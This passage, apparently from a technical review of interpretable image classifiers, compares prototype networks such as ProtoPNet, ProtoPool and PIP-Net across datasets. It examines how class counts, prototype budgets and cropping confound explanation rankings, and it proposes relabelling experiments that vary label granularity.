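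### Three prototype networks on four datasets

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on CUB, Stanford Cars, NICO and Animals with Attributes 2. All three used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a 7 by 7 feature map. PIP-Net was the most accurate on every dataset, with accuracies from 62.4% on Animals with Attributes 2 to 91.4% on NICO. Results were less uniform on the explanation measures they could compute for all four datasets.

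One of these measures is local size, the number of prototypes active in an image. Schlinge and colleagues divide each prototype's similarity score by the highest score in the image and count the prototypes whose ratio is above 0.1. If the scores are 4.0, 2.0, 0.6 and 0.2, the ratios are 1, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05, so the local size is 3. A smaller local size means a shorter explanation. The table gives the number of prototypes each network started with, the average local size, and the average local size as a share of the starting number.

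| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1,348 of 2,000 (67%) | 168 of 205 (82%) | 68 of 2,048 (3%) |
| Stanford Cars | 1,198 of 1,960 (61%) | 170 of 201 (85%) | 69 of 2,048 (3%) |
| NICO | 16 of 50 (31%) | 3 of 50 (7%) | 71 of 2,048 (3%) |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 184 of 490 (38%) | 88 of 168 (52%) | 70 of 2,048 (3%) |

PIP-Net has the smallest local size on the birds and the largest on NICO's ten animals, and tau between the two rankings is −1/3. The ranking fails to carry over mostly because the networks had different numbers of prototypes available. PIP-Net always starts with 2,048 because it uses the channels of the backbone as prototypes, while the other two networks had only 50 on NICO. Even if all 50 had been active in every image, their local size would still have been smaller than PIP-Net's 71.

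On NICO, PIP-Net activates 3% of its starting number of prototypes, ProtoPool 7% and ProtoPNet 31%, the same order as the raw counts on CUB. When shares are compared on both datasets, PIP-Net activates the smallest share on each, but ProtoPool activates a larger share than ProtoPNet on CUB and a smaller one on NICO, so Kendall's tau is 1/3.

PIP-Net's local size hardly changes between datasets, probably because training pushes each of the 49 regions in the feature map towards a single prototype. The number of strong matches therefore depends more on the number of regions than on the number of classes. Some of the active prototypes may also have no influence on the label. On Animals with Attributes 2, only 206 of PIP-Net's prototypes kept a nonzero class weight, but the formula for local size counts all 2,048.

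ProtoPNet's large local sizes partly reflect its similarity formula. In the earlier example, a squared distance of 0.01 gave a similarity of 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 gave 0.7. If the first is the best match in the image, the second has 15% of its similarity and counts as active, although it is a poor match. Differences in local size therefore reflect similarity scales as well as the length of explanations.

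### Negative weights and noise

Another measure divides the number of negative class weights by the number of positive ones. A lower ratio makes explanations easier to follow, and PIP-Net's is always zero. For the other two networks, the averages and spreads over four runs were:

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.25 ± 0.19 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
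| NICO | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.04 ± 0.07 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.29 |

ProtoPool relies on negative weights more than ProtoPNet on birds and much less on the two broad datasets. The two methods are practically equal on cars, which are also fine-grained, so granularity alone does not explain the difference. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, can represent a common car part such as a tyre with simple colours and shapes, while the features bird species share are more complex.

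The ranking of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool also reverses on the share of class weights equal to zero. On CUB the share was 99.3% for ProtoPNet and 96.0% for ProtoPool, while on NICO it was 60.3% and 89.6%. But the number of classes limits this measure. If every prototype counts only towards its own class, the share is $1 - 1/C$, where $C$ is now the number of classes. This gives 99.5% for the 200 species in CUB and 90% for the ten animals in NICO. ProtoPNet was close to this value on CUB and well below it on NICO.

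To test sensitivity to noise, Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colours of each image, blurred and compressed it, and added random noise. They then measured how much the prototypes' scores and positions changed. PIP-Net was the most robust overall, as expected from its training on altered versions of the same image. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on NICO than on the two fine-grained datasets, and ProtoPool did better than ProtoPNet on NICO and Animals with Attributes 2. They attribute this to ProtoPNet learning simple visual features when the classes are easy to tell apart.

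Their example images suggest another reversal. ProtoPool's prototypes often highlighted the background on birds and cars and focused more on the animal in the two broad datasets, while PIP-Net's highlighted the background more in the broad datasets. The evidence for this pattern is limited to a few images, because they measured background overlap only on CUB, the one dataset of the four for which they had object masks.

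The broad and fine-grained experiments also differed in ways unrelated to how similar the classes were. For NICO, Schlinge and colleagues split the images by colour so that the backgrounds in training and testing would differ. A network that had learned to recognise animals by their surroundings would therefore do badly. The CUB and Cars experiments had no such shift. On Animals with Attributes 2, the networks predicted 49 visible attributes, several for each image, instead of choosing one of 50 animals, so the results provide little evidence about explaining a choice between broad classes. Schlinge and colleagues also cropped the bird and car images to the object, which removed much of the background that a prototype could otherwise match.

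### ProtoQuant and InfoDisent

ProtoQuant and InfoDisent both add prototypes to a frozen backbone. Janusz and colleagues compared their accuracy on three fine-grained datasets and ImageNet:

| Backbone | Dataset | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CUB | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Stanford Dogs | 88.0% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.9% | 67.8% |
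| ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 87.6% | 84.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Stanford Cars | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.1% | 79.2% |

With a ResNet-50, ProtoQuant leads on ImageNet and Stanford Dogs but trails InfoDisent on CUB and Cars. This ranking matches whether a dataset overlaps with the backbone's earlier training, rather than whether the task is broad or fine-grained. Stanford Dogs is fine-grained, like CUB and Cars, but it takes its photographs from ImageNet. The backbones had been trained on ImageNet, so that training may have included many of the dog photographs.

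With ConvNeXt-Tiny, ProtoQuant also leads on CUB (birds) and Cars, so no simple rule of this kind holds. In this comparison, changing the backbone is enough to reverse the order on both datasets. It also changes the size of the lead on ImageNet, from 10 points with a ResNet-50 to less than 0.1 with ConvNeXt-Large.

These figures measure only how well the networks classify. Janusz and colleagues compared the two methods' explanations only on birds, using the spatial misalignment test and FunnyBirds, so it is unknown which method explains ImageNet classes better.

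### What changes along with granularity

At least six other things tend to change when researchers move from a broad task to a fine-grained one:

| What changes | Example | How it can affect a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 in NICO, 200 in CUB | Sets the share of zero weights that a network with separate prototypes for each class can reach |
| Concept set | five concepts for the animals, three for the bees | Raises the score of an uninformative explanation and can reorder methods on the same images |
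| Prototype budget | ProtoPNet has 50 prototypes on NICO, 2,000 on CUB | Caps the number of prototypes that can be active |
| Domain | birds, cars, flowers | Some methods depend on parts that look alike in every class, such as wheels |
| Image cropping | Schlinge and colleagues cropped only birds and cars | Hides a method's tendency to pick up the background |
| Overlap with pretraining data | Stanford Dogs comes from ImageNet | Favours methods that depend heavily on the original features |

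The amount of training data can also change, as it did between the animals and the bees. Researchers could remove some of these differences with little effort by using the same number of classes, cropping all images or none, and giving every network the same number of prototypes per class. Domain is the hardest to hold fixed, because standard fine-grained datasets usually cover a single category, while broad ones mix many.

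### Relabelling the same images

Researchers can avoid the problem of domain by using a hierarchy of labels, which lets them change the granularity of a task without changing the images. A photograph of a bee, for example, can be labeled by species, family or order. Suppose a dataset has 120 species that belong to 30 families and 10 orders. Researchers would train the same network three times, once with each level of label, keeping the starting weights, images and cropping the same. They would then run every explanation method on the same test images and compute tau between each pair of the three rankings.

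The number of classes still falls from 120 species to 10 orders. To separate the effect of this change, researchers could add a fourth task that randomly assigns the 120 species to 10 groups of 12. If the orders also have 12 species each, this task has the same images and the same number and size of classes as the order task. But two closely related species will be in different groups about 90% of the time, so the classifier has to tell them apart. If the methods rank differently for orders and for random groups, the number of classes cannot be the reason. One weakness of this control is that the species in a random group share no particular look, so no single concept or prototype can represent the whole group. A second control could compare ten species from one order with ten species from ten different orders, which keeps natural classes but uses different images.

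A study of prototype-based methods also has to fix either the total number of prototypes or the number per class. With a total of 1,200, each species gets 10 prototypes and each order gets 120. With 10 per class, the order task has only 100 in total. Fixing one number changes the other between tasks, so a careful study would report results for both choices. Concept-based methods could use the same list of concepts at every level, provided that it includes properties that separate orders as well as ones that separate species.

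The measure must also mean the same thing at every level. One candidate is the contrastive measure proposed earlier, which tracks the margin between the predicted class and its closest competitor. Researchers would also repeat training several times at each level. Granularity would be a plausible cause of a change in ranking only if Kendall's tau were clearly lower between levels than between repeated runs at the same level. Comparing more methods would also help, since ten methods give 45 pairs, while most existing comparisons have only three.

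The closest existing study, *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (Cole, Wilber and colleagues, 2022), concerns heat maps. They built a dataset of 500 animal species labeled at seven biological levels, from kingdom to species. They trained classifiers on the same 138,000 images with labels from different levels and measured how well the heat maps located the animal. Coarser labels raised the score of class activation maps by 5.1 points and that of another method, CutMix, by 6.6. The choice of label level affected the score much more than the choice of method.

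The 1.5-point difference between those two gains could change a ranking, since the same two methods are only 0.2 points apart on ImageNet and 0.3 on CUB in the comparison reprinted in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The test also favours coarse labels because a heat map scores higher for covering the whole animal, whether or not that makes it a better explanation. If two species differ only in their beaks, a map that highlights the beak explains the choice well but scores badly.

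Other studies that relabel images do not evaluate explanations. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) measures how training on fine-grained labels affects accuracy on coarse classes. *Grafit* (2020) trains on wildlife photographs at several levels of the taxonomy and measures how well the model classifies images and retrieves similar ones. No published study appears to have run the relabelling test on concept-based or prototype-based explanations.

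A version that takes less work would keep the same classifier and change only the class being explained, from one breed to dogs in general, as Elisha and colleagues did for heat maps. This keeps the features, the images and the number of classes fixed. But the network has still learned to separate breeds, so its features may differ from those of a network trained only to recognise dogs.

The data for the full test already exist. Cole and colleagues describe the label hierarchies of both CUB and their own dataset as consistent, meaning that labels at the same level are about equally specific. Researchers could group CUB's species by family and order and compute part-based measures such as consistency and purity at every level, since the part annotations don't depend on the class labels. All the classes would still be birds, so even the broadest version would be a narrower test than telling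 a zebra from a turtle. The dataset of 500 species covers a much wider range of animals, but it has only bounding boxes, not part annotations.
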